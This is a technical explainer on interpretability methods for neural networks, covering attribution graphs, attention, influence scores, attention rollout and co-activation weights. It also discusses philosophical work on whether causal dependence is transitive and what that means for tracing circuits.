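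The multiple-choice case had a similar explanation. The relevant heads tended to attend to "correct answer" features on any prompt, and did so more when the context required a choice between options. The researchers tested this mechanism by suppressing those features on the right option and adding them to a wrong one, and they report that the results supported it.

In another example, similar sets of features lead to opposite answers. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features behind the answer received strong inputs from the word "banana", and the differences between those inputs didn't explain the change of answer. But the inputs came through different heads, with one set attending to "banana" when the colour fitted and another when it did not. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input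 that decides where these heads attend changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The original type of graph would have summed over the heads and lost this distinction.

### What remains unexplained about attention

The pairwise breakdown explains attention scores, but the weight on each position also depends on the scores at other positions. If a head can attend to only two positions and each has a score of 3, they receive equal weights. Adding 2 to both scores leaves the weights unchanged, so a pair of features can contribute heavily to a score without affecting where the head attends. Kamath and colleagues calculate contributions at every position, but researchers still have to inspect them by hand to find out why a head did not attend elsewhere.

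The new method is also less precise than the old one because it uses autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders. The parts of edges that pass through MLPs are therefore no longer linear, and may be accurate only very close to the original input. Kamath and colleagues tried other designs, including a transcoder-like replacement for attention layers, but errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

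Individual heads may not be the right unit either. Anthropic's interpretability team has reported significant evidence of "attention superposition", in which several heads together perform one attentional function. Explaining each head separately could then miss what they do together. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a sparse replacement for attention layers to separate such functions. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs for the language model Qwen3-1.7B that include units of this kind alongside transcoder features.

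Frozen attention is still common, however. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) holds attention fixed when tracing how a model combines images and text. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) do the same in the software library they describe in *CLT-Forge*, though they name attention as an important next step. Most attribution graphs therefore still can't show whether a feature made a difference by changing the model's attention patterns.

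### Features that stay off

An attribution graph normally contains only active features, a small fraction of the millions available. But a feature can matter because something kept it off. Ameisen and colleagues found that features for known people or familiar questions suppress "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive and therefore missing from the graph.

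Suppose other parts of the network add 4 to the input of such a feature, the features for Michael Jordan subtract 5, and the threshold is 2. The total is −1, so the feature stays off. Without the Michael Jordan features, the input would be 4, the feature would switch on, and the model might decline to answer. The answer would then depend on the Michael Jordan features partly through an effect that the graph doesn't show.

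A researcher can add an inactive feature to the graph, because its incoming contributions are as easy to calculate as an active feature's, but it is hard to know which one to add. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and focusing on features active in at least one prompt of each pair. They also suggest removing active features one at a time and recording which inactive ones switch on. This would find features held back by a single suppressor, but would miss those held back by two suppressors when either alone is enough.

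### Error nodes

The error terms that make the local model exact also appear as nodes in the graph. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backwards ends if it reaches one. Each error node represents the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reconstruct, which researchers usually can't interpret. In the original network, that part depended on earlier components just as the rest did, so the graph leaves out any influence that an earlier feature had through it.

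Ameisen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a user hides a request for password-stealing software in scrambled capitals and misspelt words. The model refuses, and the graph shows active features related to refusal. But nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so readers cannot trace what caused the refusal. In the later work on attention, Kamath and colleagues could show how the "correct answer" features directed attention to option B, but error nodes again hid much of the computation that identified 1945 as correct.

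The "replacement score" measures how much of a graph avoids this problem. It is the share of the total path strength from the prompt's tokens to the output that passes through no error nodes. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' graph scored 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with ordinary transcoders. Draye and colleagues report scores of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), a transcoder that shares a fixed number of active features across layers scored 0.04 higher than one that fixes the number for each layer.

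Better transcoders thus leave fewer paths that end in an error node. But the score comes entirely from the replacement model's graph, so a high value doesn't show that the original network uses the same paths. Ameisen and colleagues warn that a cross-layer transcoder could reconstruct every MLP output perfectly on its training data and still compute those outputs in a different way.

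## Unsigned path strengths, attention products and co-activation weights

To decide which nodes to keep when pruning an attribution graph, Ameisen and colleagues rank them by an influence score, a sum over paths that ignores signs. Attention rollout does a similar calculation with attention weights, and other scores combine a network's weights with how often two features are active together. None of these scores measures the effect of a specified change to the network, so only experiments can show how well they predict such effects.

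### The influence score

To compute the score, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for the node it enters, so that each node's inputs sum to 1. Let A be the resulting matrix, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The signed version of this series gave exact total effects in a linear network. Here each entry of B is the sum of the strengths of all paths from one node to another, where a path's strength is the product of the shares along it. If the graph includes several candidates for the next token, a node's influence score is the average of its entries for those candidates, weighted by their probabilities.

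The score is easier to picture as a random walk that starts at the output and keeps stepping back to one of the current node's inputs, choosing each input with probability equal to its share. A node's influence on the output is the probability that the walk passes through it, so it can't exceed 1. The walk ends at a prompt token or an error node, and the probability that it ends at a prompt token is the replacement score from the last section.

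Suppose feature s contributes 2 to each of the features m₁ and m₂. Feature m₁ contributes 2 to the output y, and m₂ contributes −2. There are no other inputs.

| | Path through m₁ | Path through m₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed effect of s on y | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Influence of s on y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Removing s switches off both m₁ and m₂ and leaves y unchanged, yet s has the highest possible influence score. Ameisen and colleagues mention a variant that sets negative edges to 0 instead of taking absolute values. In this example, the variant deletes the path through m₂ and gives the path through m₁ full weight, so s still scores 1.

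An unsigned share can also understate a feature's effect. If y receives 10 from one feature, −10 from another and 1 from a third, the third feature's share is 1/21, or about 0.05, but removing that feature would reduce y from 1 to 0.

### Why a pruning score might ignore signs

Ameisen and colleagues use the score to choose which parts of a graph to show, so s should rank highly. Pruning by a signed score would remove s and leave m₁ and m₂ in the graph with nothing to explain why they were active. Someone who wanted to know why removing m₂ raises y would then be unable to see what activated m₂.

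Pruning first ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together account for about 80 per cent of the total. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target's input by the target's influence, and keeps the highest-scoring edges that together account for 98 per cent of the total edge score. These settings typically leave about a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges.

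Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. They measure what pruning loses with a "completeness score", which is how much of the input to the most influential nodes the graph still accounts for. This score is unrelated to completeness in integrated gradients. On one acronym prompt, lowering the node threshold from 95 to 80 per cent cut the graph from 236 nodes to 55 and the completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70.

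The powers of A also separate paths by length. On the "Copenhagen" prompt from the last section, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders.

### How well influence predicts ablation effects

Ameisen and colleagues tested the influence score by removing each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measuring the resulting change in the model's predictions with KL divergence. Influence predicted the size of the change best, followed by the strength of the feature's direct edge to the output and then by the feature's activation. Multi-step paths therefore carry information that direct edges lack.

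They also compared one feature's influence on another with how much the second feature's activation changed when they ablated the first. The Spearman (rank) correlation across the 20 prompts was 0.72. In three graphs they plotted, few pairs had high influence but no ablation effect, so complete cancellation, as in the example above, was uncommon in those graphs.

Neither test measures the direction of an effect. The KL divergence is positive whether a feature helped or hurt the predicted token, and for pairs of features the researchers took the absolute value of the effect. A correlation of 0.72 means that influence is a fairly good guide to which effects are large, but not to whether a feature supports or suppresses the output.

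The interventions were also narrower than full ablations. The researchers held attention patterns fixed and clamped the MLP outputs in a range of layers, so the measured effects are not total effects as defined earlier. They point out that an intervention with attention frozen is almost certain to confirm a direct edge, because that edge is a fixed linear weight. Agreement on effects two or more steps away is the informative part of the test.

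A separate comparison suggests that longer chains are less reliable. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer.

### Cancellation before and after taking absolute values

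Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, apply the same approach to FLUX.1[schnell], a text-to-image model. Each graph explains one feature at one position and one generation step. They prune each graph by the summed strength of all paths to that feature, with the same thresholds of 80 and 98 per cent.

An image has 1,024 positions in this model, so graphs for image features start with a median of 10,356 nodes. To shrink them, Mazur and colleagues merge all copies of a feature at different positions and sum their signed contributions. This leaves roughly 900 to 1,000 nodes, but they acknowledge that merging can hide cancellations.

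Opposite contributions from different parts of an image can add up to a merged edge of 0, as with edge scores pooled over token positions, and the feature then gets an influence score of 0. In the earlier example, the two effects of s also cancelled completely, but s scored 1 because the paths through m₁ and m₂ meet after signs are discarded. Contributions from different parts of an image are merged before that step. A low influence score can therefore mean that a feature does little anywhere or that its effects at different positions cancel.

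To test their graphs, Mazur and colleagues scaled groups of features up or down and had raters label the final images without knowing which images had been altered. Changes guided by the graphs achieved results that changing a single feature did not. This is evidence that the graphs help find features to change, but it is weaker evidence about any one path, because each test altered whole features and measured the effect on the final image.

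### Counting components with and without signs

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026), a single-author preprint from September, measures how much the contributions of a network's components cancel out. The components are individual MLP neurons and individual channels of attention heads (single entries of a head's value vector). Each component's contribution is its activation multiplied by how far the vector it writes points towards the predicted token's logit. This is the strength of a path with only one edge.

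Oskin asks how many components account for 90 per cent of a prediction. The answer depends on which total is used. Suppose six components contribute 3, 2, 2, 1, −4 and −3, for a net total of 1. The first component alone exceeds 90 per cent of the net total. Reaching 90 per cent of the positive total of 8 takes all four positive components, and reaching 90 per cent of the absolute total of 15 takes the five components largest in magnitude.

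The gap is very large in real models. Oskin trained a model with the GPT-2 small architecture, which has 46,080 such components, and took the median over 115 fairly confident predictions.

| Total used | Components needed for 90% |
|---|---|
| Net | 53 |
| Positive contributions only | 11,974 |
| Absolute values | 23,971 |

In this model, the contributions against the predicted token totaled 20 times the net. Across eighteen models, six of which Oskin trained, the median was seven times the net. In the twelve models trained by others, the net count ranged from 31 to 330 components, and the absolute count was 106 to 1,102 times as large.

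Oskin argues that the net count is the right one and that most of the opposing contributions are a by-product of how the network carries information between layers. To check this, he looked at tokens the model nearly predicted. If the opposing contributions were a mechanism for rejecting particular tokens, these tokens should have more of them than other candidates. In his main model, the ratio of negative to positive contributions was 0.96 for the nearly predicted token, 0.97 for other plausible candidates and 1.02 for random words.

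This supports his reading of the negative contributions, but it doesn't make the other positive ones irrelevant. In the example with six components, the net count is one, yet removing any of the four positive components would bring the total to 0 or below. The net count is small partly because it adds the largest positive contributions first and stops before reaching any negative ones. Ablation is needed to test whether the output depends on the components left out.

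### Removing components and keeping them

Oskin removed the strongest contributors in order until the model's top prediction changed, which took a median of 13 components. Removing the same number at random changed at most 5 per cent of predictions. Removals based on signed ranking also had more specific effects than those based on unsigned ranking. When he removed 16 components by signed ranking, the predicted token's logit fell by 5.1 times the average change in other logits, compared with 2.9 times when he ranked by absolute value. Unsigned ranking did worse because it also selects components that lower the predicted token's logit, and removing those can raise it.

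Even with signed contributions, removing components lowered the logit by only 42 to 50 per cent of the sum of their contributions, because the remaining components responded to the change. On 11 to 28 per cent of predictions, depending on the model, removing more components restored a prediction that a smaller removal had changed. The prediction changes when the 13 components are removed together, so the figure does not mean that it depends on each of them separately.

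Next, Oskin looked for sets of components that could produce the prediction alone. He kept a few components at the final position, set all the others there to zero, and let the kept ones recompute while the other positions ran normally. A search that added and removed components found sets with a median size of eight. The median excludes predictions that the model still made with no components kept and those for which the search found no working set. In the twelve outside models, he reports sets of two to sixteen components.

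The eight components with the highest contributions reproduced the prediction in only 7 per cent of cases, and eight random components never did. A ranking by contribution is thus a poor guide to which components work as a group, probably because a strong contributor may be inactive once its own inputs are gone.

A prediction doesn't necessarily depend on a component in a sufficient set, either. When Oskin started the search from different places, the search often found different sets for the same prediction, and about a fifth of the pairs had no component in common. If two separate sets can each produce the answer, the model might still give it after losing either one.

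The choice of replacement value also affects the result. When Oskin kept only the components that his accounting had identified, the prediction survived in 33 per cent of cases if he set the rest to zero, but in only 3 per cent if he took the rest from another input. Zeroing also removes the contributions against the predicted token, which makes a kept set look better than it is. The sets found by his search seem more robust to this choice. Their median size was 18 components when he replaced the rest with a typical layer update and 16 when he set it to zero. Both figures come from a different version of the search from the one that found sets of eight.

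### From single contributions to paths

Oskin's calculation credits a component only for what it writes directly to the output, so a component that works entirely through later ones gets no credit, however much the prediction depends on it. He therefore repeats the calculation one step back to find which earlier components contribute to each neuron's input. Removing the eight strongest contributors to a neuron reduced its activation to about a third, while removing eight random components left it unchanged.

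Cancellation was even more severe at this step. About a dozen suppliers accounted for 90 per cent of a neuron's net input, but it took many thousands to account for 90 per cent of the absolute total. This affects any score that divides by an absolute total at every link. Suppose the opposing contributions add up to seven times the net input. The supporting ones then add up to eight times the net, and the absolute total is 15 times the net. A component that supplies half of the net has an unsigned share of 1/30. Over two such links, the unsigned path strength is 1/900, while the signed one is 1/4.

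Ranking by unsigned strength would still work if every node had the same amount of cancellation, but nothing guarantees that. Attribution graphs may have less cancellation, since their nodes are sparse features and only around a hundred are active at each token. Oskin's figures are for neurons and attention channels, so they don't measure how much features cancel.

In an appendix, he considers how to score whole paths. Many paths share edges, but he points out that this causes no double counting when contributions are signed and the computation is locally linear. Interventions cause the difficulty, because removing components changes what the remaining ones compute. As a next step, he suggests ranking components by their signed path sums, but he doesn't test this.

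### Attention rollout and attention flow

Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema introduced two path scores in 2020 that use only attention weights. Both start from a graph with one node for each token after each layer. Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, write the strength of the edge from token j to token i in layer l as

c = ½ (Āᵢⱼ + δᵢⱼ)

where Āᵢⱼ is the attention weight averaged over heads, and δᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are the same token and 0 otherwise. The second term represents the residual stream.

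Attention rollout multiplies these strengths along each path from an input token to the answer's position and adds the products over all paths. Attention flow treats the strengths as pipe capacities and computes the largest possible flow from the token to the answer. As Oskin notes, this measures how much could travel along a route, not how much does, and the method can't handle signed contributions because capacities can't be negative.

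Like the influence score, rollout is a sum of products of positive shares. But an attention weight doesn't show what a head does with the text it reads. In the last section's example, three routes between two features contributed 1.5, 0.8 and −1.4. The negative sign came from the head's matrices, so rollout would count that route as positive.

### Early tokens have more paths

Rollout and flow have a further problem in language models, where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A path must keep its position or move forwards at each layer. With two layers, the token just before the answer's position has two paths to it, and the token three places back has four. In general, a token d positions back in a network with L layers has

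number of paths = (d + L − 1)! / (d! (L − 1)!)

With 28 layers, that gives 28 paths for the previous token and about 3 × 10²⁷ for a token 100 places back.

Jin and colleagues prove that if every edge has the same strength, rollout is proportional to the number of paths and attention flow grows linearly with distance. Both methods then rank the earliest tokens highest, even though no token is more relevant than another. The bias persisted with real attention weights, which aren't equal. In three Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts. Rollout also favoured early tokens, and its scores correlated negatively with closeness to the answer (−0.91 to −0.54).

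Jin and colleagues propose scoring each token by its single best path instead. They define an edge's resistance as 1/c, where c is its strength, and add the resistances along each path. The token's score is the inverse of the lowest total. A path with edge strengths of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 has a resistance of 2 + 2 + 10 = 14. A path with three edges of 0.25 has a resistance of 12, so the method prefers it, even though the first path has the larger product. The method penalises weak links heavily, and a token's score doesn't rise just because it has more paths.

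### Testing attention scores against replaced tokens

To compare the scores, Jin and colleagues replaced tokens in the prompt and measured how much the model's preference for its answer changed. The prompts asked the model to look up an entry in a list or copy a word from a Wikipedia paragraph. For each of 12 tokens per prompt, they tried two replacements and averaged the absolute changes.

They first planned a score that combines all paths, as flow does, but switched to the single best path after exploratory tests. They then fixed the code and the decision rule before measuring any effects on 576 new prompts from four models. On these prompts, the RIFT scores had an average rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.68 with the replacement effects, depending on the model and task. The scores beat rollout, flow and plain distance from the answer in every planned comparison. The effects were noisy, since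 two different replacements for the same token agreed with each other only at 0.59 to 0.71.

This is good evidence that adding more paths can make a score worse at finding the tokens that matter, most clearly in tasks where the model copies an answer from its prompt. In 94 to 100 per cent of prompts, the best path from the token holding the answer reached the final position in a single jump, so the tests are weaker evidence about information that passes through several tokens on the way. As with the influence score, the comparison used absolute effects, so a token with a high score could have pushed the model away from the right answer.

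### Connections that a network never uses

The scores so far describe one prompt at a time. Ameisen and colleagues also wanted to know how features interact across all prompts. For this they use the part of a virtual weight that runs directly along the residual stream:

V = (sum of the vectors that s writes before t's layer) · (encoder vector of t)

V is the same on every prompt, like the dot products that Dunefsky and colleagues used. Multiplying V by the activation of s gives the direct part of an edge.

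A connection with a large V may never be used. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so many of their vectors overlap by accident. Ameisen and colleagues call the resulting connections interference. When they listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

They then examined the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens of text. A significant proportion of even the extremely large positive weights linked features that were never active together. They treat this as suggestive rather than conclusive, because the right context might not have appeared in the sample. This check also doesn't work for negative weights, since a feature that strongly suppresses another may be the reason the two are never active together.

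### Weighting connections by co-activation

To filter out interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiply V by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active. They call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

TWERA = V × E[aₛ aₜ] / E[aₜ]

where aₛ and aₜ are the activations of source and target and E is an average over many tokens. If two features are never active together, the score is 0. When they ranked the game feature's connections this way, many more of them were interpretable.

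An example shows what the score keeps and loses. Suppose a target and four sources each have an activation of 10 whenever they are on, and the target has a threshold of 3.

| Source | V | Where the source is on | TWERA | Target's activation there, with source → without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant companion | 0.05 | Everywhere the target is on | 0.5 | 10 → 9.5 |
| Occasional contributor | 0.4 | A tenth of the places where the target is on | 0.4 | 10 → 6 |
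| Interference | 0.2 | Only where the target is off anyway | 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Suppressor | −2 | Only where it keeps the target off | 0 | 0 → 10 |

TWERA correctly removes the interference, but it also removes the suppressor, the source whose absence would change the target most. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the score handles inhibition poorly. TWERA also ranks the source that is always active with the target above the one that contributes only occasionally, although removing the occasional one has eight times the effect on tokens where it is active. Because TWERA averages over many tokens, it can't show what made the difference on a particular token.

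Correlation between two features can raise the TWERA value of the connection between them. In the background section's example, features A and B rose and fell together because they read the same attention head, and A had no effect on B. If V were exactly 0, TWERA would also be 0. But if A's vectors happened to overlap even slightly with B's encoder, the features' constant co-activation would multiply that overlap into a much stronger connection. Ameisen and colleagues found many connections with extremely small virtual weights and high TWERA values, and they conclude that TWERA relies heavily on co-activation instead of merely removing interference.

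Their other solution is to study only features that are active on a narrow task. For addition, they ran 10,000 prompts of the form "a + b =", with numbers from 0 to 99, and kept the features active on at least 10 prompts. Most of the remaining connections made sense without weighting. For example, features that detect a number ending in 6 being added to one ending in 9 promoted answers ending in 5. This restriction uses activity only to choose the features, so correlation doesn't alter the strength of the connections between them.

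Mazur and colleagues compared graph-based selection with co-activation in their image model. They tried to correct a colour prior, the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour, with the same limit on changes for each method. Changing features chosen from the attribution graph fixed the colour more often than changing the target feature alone, and it destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they were active at the same time.

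## Why dependence at every link need not give dependence from end to end

A relation is transitive if it always carries over from link to link, as "taller than" does. Counterfactual dependence is not transitive, so C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. One experiment can confirm that A changes B, and another that B changes C, yet removing A may leave C as it was. Many of the scores described so far judge a whole path from measurements of its links, so they rely, at least loosely, on dependence carrying over.

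### Dependence and causation by a chain

Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, distinguished counterfactual dependence from causation. On his account, one event causes another if a chain of events links them, each depending on the one before. He wrote that "Causation must always be transitive; causal dependence may not be", so a cause need not make a difference to its effect.

Lewis wanted the second relation because of cases with backups. Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, describes a trainee assassin who shoots and kills a victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The death does not depend on the trainee's shot, because the supervisor would have killed the victim anyway. But the bullet in flight depends on the shot, and the death depends on the bullet, because the supervisor does not shoot once the trainee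 has. Treating this chain as causation gives the natural verdict that the trainee killed the victim.

A researcher who traces a chain of dependent parts through a network has therefore found a cause in Lewis's sense, but has not yet shown that the output would have been different without the first part.

### When a second path offsets the first

The best-known counterexample comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker sees it and ducks, and the hiker survives. Let A be 1 if the boulder falls, B be 1 if the hiker ducks, and C be 1 if the hiker survives. Then

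B = A

C = 1 − A + AB

| Situation | A (boulder) | B (duck) | C (survival) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The boulder falls but the hiker doesn't duck | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The boulder never falls | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but survival does not depend on the boulder. The boulder affects survival along two paths. It puts the hiker in danger directly, and it prompts the hiker to duck, which removes the danger.

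Several of the earlier scores are misleading here. If A is changed only along the path through B, the boulder still comes but the hiker doesn't react, so C falls from 1 to 0. Path patching would therefore correctly report a large effect for this path, even though the total effect of A is 0. At the actual values, the derivative along the path through B is 1 and the direct derivative is −1 + B = 0, so activation times gradient wrongly predicts that removing the boulder would lower C by 1. Averaging the derivatives from A = 0 to A = 1 gives ½ for the path through B and −½ for the direct path. These sum to 0, which is the right answer in this case.

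Halpern (2016), in *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, gives an everyday example with the same structure. Hot weather briefly raises a person's core temperature. This rise triggers the body's cooling response, which returns the temperature to normal. Each step depends on the one before, but nobody would say that the hot weather made the final temperature normal.

### When the change is of the wrong kind

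Dependence can also fail along a single path, with no other path offsetting the effect. In an example from the philosopher Michael McDermott, a right-handed terrorist plans to press a button that detonates a bomb. A dog bites his right hand, so he presses the button with his left, and the bomb explodes. Let D be 1 if the dog bites and 0 if it doesn't. Let P be 0 if he doesn't press the button, 1 if he uses his right hand and 2 if he uses his left. Then P = 1 + D, and the bomb explodes if P is 1 or 2.

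| Situation | D (bite) | P (press) | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| No bite | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| He doesn't press the button | 1 | 0 | No |

The bite changes P from 1 to 2, but the explosion depends only on whether P is 0. Hitchcock calls this a failure of composition. Each of the two functions has an output that varies with its input, but applying one after the other gives a constant.

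Dependence can also fail to carry through a chain when the quantities are graded. In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2000) describes each link as a pattern that maps possible changes in the cause to changes in the effect. A pattern may map many different changes to the same result. If all the values of B that A can produce lead to the same value of C, changing A makes no difference to C.

Saturated attention is a simple case. In the earlier example, a head could attend to two positions with scores of 10 and 0. If component A supplies 2 of the 10, removing it lowers the first score to 8, but the attention weight on that position falls only from 0.99995 to 0.9997. The score depends on A and the weight depends on the score, yet removing A hardly affects the weight.

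The philosopher L. A. Paul replies that the dog bite case doesn't contain a real chain. The bite affects which hand presses the button, while the explosion depends on the button being pressed at all, so the effect of the bite and the cause of the explosion are different aspects of one event. Hitchcock treats this as a proposal about how to use causal language, which leaves the pattern of dependence unchanged. In *Transitivity and proportionality in causation*, McDonnell (2018) notes that philosophers widely regard such mismatches as the easiest counterexamples to resolve, but offers a new one that the existing strategy can't handle.

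Paul's reply is still useful advice for interpretability. If a node in a diagram combines several quantities, the arrow into it and the arrow out of it may concern different ones. Splitting the node into separate quantities can reveal this mismatch.

### Testing each route separately

Hitchcock rejects transitivity and instead identifies causes by the routes that connect them to their effects. A route from X to Z is active if Z depends on X when every intermediate variable off the route stays at its actual value. X causes Z if at least one route between them is active in a suitable model.

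In the assassin case, the direct route from the trainee to the victim is active because, if we hold fixed that the supervisor doesn't shoot, the victim dies only if the trainee shoots. The dog bite has only one route to the explosion, so there is no variable off the route to hold fixed. That route is inactive because the explosion happens with or without the bite. The boulder's direct route is inactive because a hiker who ducks survives with or without a boulder. The route through the duck is also inactive. The only other route is direct, so it has no intermediate variable to hold fixed, and the hiker survives whether or not the boulder falls. Hitchcock reaches the common-sense verdict in all three cases without assuming that causation is transitive.

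However, his verdict on the boulder depends on which variables the model includes. He considers adding a variable for whether the boulder is a metre from the hiker's head, by which time it is too late to duck. If we hold that variable at "yes" but suppose that the boulder never fell, the hiker sees nothing, doesn't duck and dies, so the route through the duck becomes active. Hitchcock excludes the extra variable because a boulder that arrives without having fallen is too far-fetched to take seriously.

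Path patching deliberately creates such combinations, and its result describes a route whether or not they are far-fetched. Adding the variable changes whether the route through the hiker's ducking is active, but the hiker survives without the boulder in both models.

### The case for transitive causation

Lewis still accepted transitivity in 2000. He describes the counterexamples as conflicts between Black and Red, in which Black makes a move, Red counters it, and the countermove wins the game for Red. Lewis thinks Black's move caused Red's victory, and offers three explanations for why people resist saying so. First, Red might have won sooner without Black's move, so the move also prevented an earlier victory, and people wrongly assume that it can't have done both. Second, moves of that kind usually help Black. Third, people notice that Red would have won anyway, but anyone who accepts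 that the trainee assassin killed his victim already accepts that a cause need not make that sort of difference.

He adds that historians work this way, following a chain of events and concluding that its beginning caused its end, because over long periods they can rarely know what would have happened otherwise.

Paul and Hall also think an adequate theory of causation should preserve transitivity. Halpern reports that they suggest working out when the inference from link to link is safe. In *Two Concepts of Causation*, Hall separates dependence from "production", in which one event helps to bring about another. According to *Causes and Explanations*, he holds that production is transitive and dependence is not.

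These philosophers disagree about what counts as a cause, but they agree about what would have happened. Lewis concedes that Black's move "did not matter". His defence therefore does not support inferring a difference in the output from a chain of strong links. It does support the more modest claim that a chain describes how the network arrived at its output.

### When dependence does carry through

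Halpern sets out conditions under which the inference is valid. Suppose that B depends on A and C depends on B, and let c be the actual value of C. Then C depends on A if there are values a′, b′ and c′ such that

1. setting A to a′ gives B the value b′,
2. setting A to a′ and B to b′ gives C the value c′, and
3. c′ is different from c.

The paper's title mentions only sufficient conditions, but Halpern also proves that such values exist whenever C depends on A, so Mueller is right to report the conditions as necessary and sufficient. They are of little practical help, though. With everything else fixed, setting A to a′ always gives B some value, so the first condition holds automatically. The other two then amount to C changing when A changes. Checking them means changing A and looking at C, which would answer the original question directly.

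A second set of conditions is more informative. Dependence carries through if

- for every value that B can take, some value of A produces it, and
- B lies on every path from A to C.

The dog bite fails the condition on values, because the terrorist presses the button whether or not the dog bites. The boulder fails the condition on paths, because it can also affect the hiker's survival by a path that does not include ducking. Halpern gives a case that meets both conditions. A student's top grade gets her into Cornell, so she moves to Ithaca. Her grade can affect where she lives only through which university admits her, and with different grades she would have gone to different universities.

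These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as Mueller also reports. If two paths affect C in opposite directions without cancelling, C still depends on A. The condition on values is also stronger than necessary. The proof uses only one alternative value of B, so it is enough that A can move B to some value that would change C.

Halpern suspects that the inference feels safe because most everyday chains meet conditions like these. For example, if nobody strikes the first billiard ball, it stays still, and so do the others. He bases this on introspection and an informal poll of colleagues, neither of which shows whether chains of neural network components meet such conditions.

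### Mueller's argument about neural networks

Mueller argues that dependence in neural networks will generally not be transitive. The argument has four steps.

1. Either of Halpern's sets of conditions would guarantee that dependence carries through.
2. The first set is unlikely to hold, because many neurons influence B at once, and A is unlikely to be able to give B a particular value alone.
3. The second set is unlikely to hold, because B is rarely on every path. If A and C are neurons and B is one of n neurons in a layer between them, n paths lead from A to C through that layer, and the number grows exponentially with more layers.
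4. By default, then, researchers should assume that dependence does not carry through, unless B is a bottleneck through which all of A's influence on C must pass.

Step 2 doesn't follow from Halpern's conditions, which apply in a fixed context. In a network, the prompt and the weights fix everything outside the intervention, so changing A gives B a definite new value no matter how many other neurons feed into it. Having many inputs matters instead because each supplies only a small part of B, so removing one may change B too little to affect C, as in the attention example.

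Step 3 is sound, but its conditions are not necessary for C to depend on A. When other paths exist, C may still depend on A, though this is no longer guaranteed.

The argument therefore supports caution more than it supports a claim about how often dependence fails. Some evidence suggests that dependence often survives from end to end. In the attribution graphs that Ameisen and colleagues plotted, few pairs of features had high influence but no ablation effect. Those tests held attention patterns fixed, which may have removed some offsetting paths.

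Mueller's practical advice follows from the weaker conclusion alone. He recommends treating every edge in a circuit as a local relationship, and staying agnostic about dependence between parts that no edge joins directly unless there is a specific reason to think it carries through. This advice doesn't apply to edges whose scores already measure an effect on the final output, such as those scored by EAP.

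Mueller argues that when effects are continuous, as they are in a network, the problem becomes one of size. A can have a large effect on B, and B a large effect on the output, while A has a tiny effect on the output. Mueller is responding to the objection that the counterexamples involve events that either happen or don't, whereas with continuous activations the last step would still depend on the first to some degree. Researchers also turn continuous effects back into yes-or-no claims when they keep only the parts above a chosen threshold.

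### Could the residual stream be a bottleneck?

Mueller sees no reason to expect bottlenecks at the level of neurons, heads or features. He suggests that the residual stream could be a bottleneck, since it collects all the information at the end of a layer. A chain would then be transitive if its intermediate node were the whole residual vector, but such a large node would be hard to interpret.

In a transformer, the node would have to include the stream at every token position, because attention can carry A's influence through other positions. Even then, a bottleneck is not enough. Suppose the stream holds two numbers, one written by A and one by another component D, and C reads only D's:

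B = (A, D)

C = D

| Run | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | (2, 5) | 5 |
| B replaced with (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| A set to 0 | (0, 5) | 5 |

Changing A changes B, and replacing B changes C, so there is dependence at both links. But C does not depend on A, even though every path from A to C goes through B. The example meets Halpern's condition on paths but not his condition on values, because A can set only one of the two numbers. The dog bite example has the same structure.

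Even in an ordinary network, dependence at every link can fail to give dependence from end to end. Each later component responds strongly to only some directions in the residual stream, and two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional stream typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 in absolute value. A component can therefore make a large change to the stream that has little effect on a later component.

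The inference is safer when the mediator is a single number on the only route. If B = f(A) and C = g(B), the chain rule gives

dC/dA = g′(B) × f′(A)

If neither derivative is zero, their product is not zero, so a small enough change in A must change C. When B is a vector, the chain rule adds up one product for each entry of B. In the two-number example, B responds to A at the rates (1, 0), and C responds to B at the rates (0, 1). Neither link is zero, but the sum is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0.

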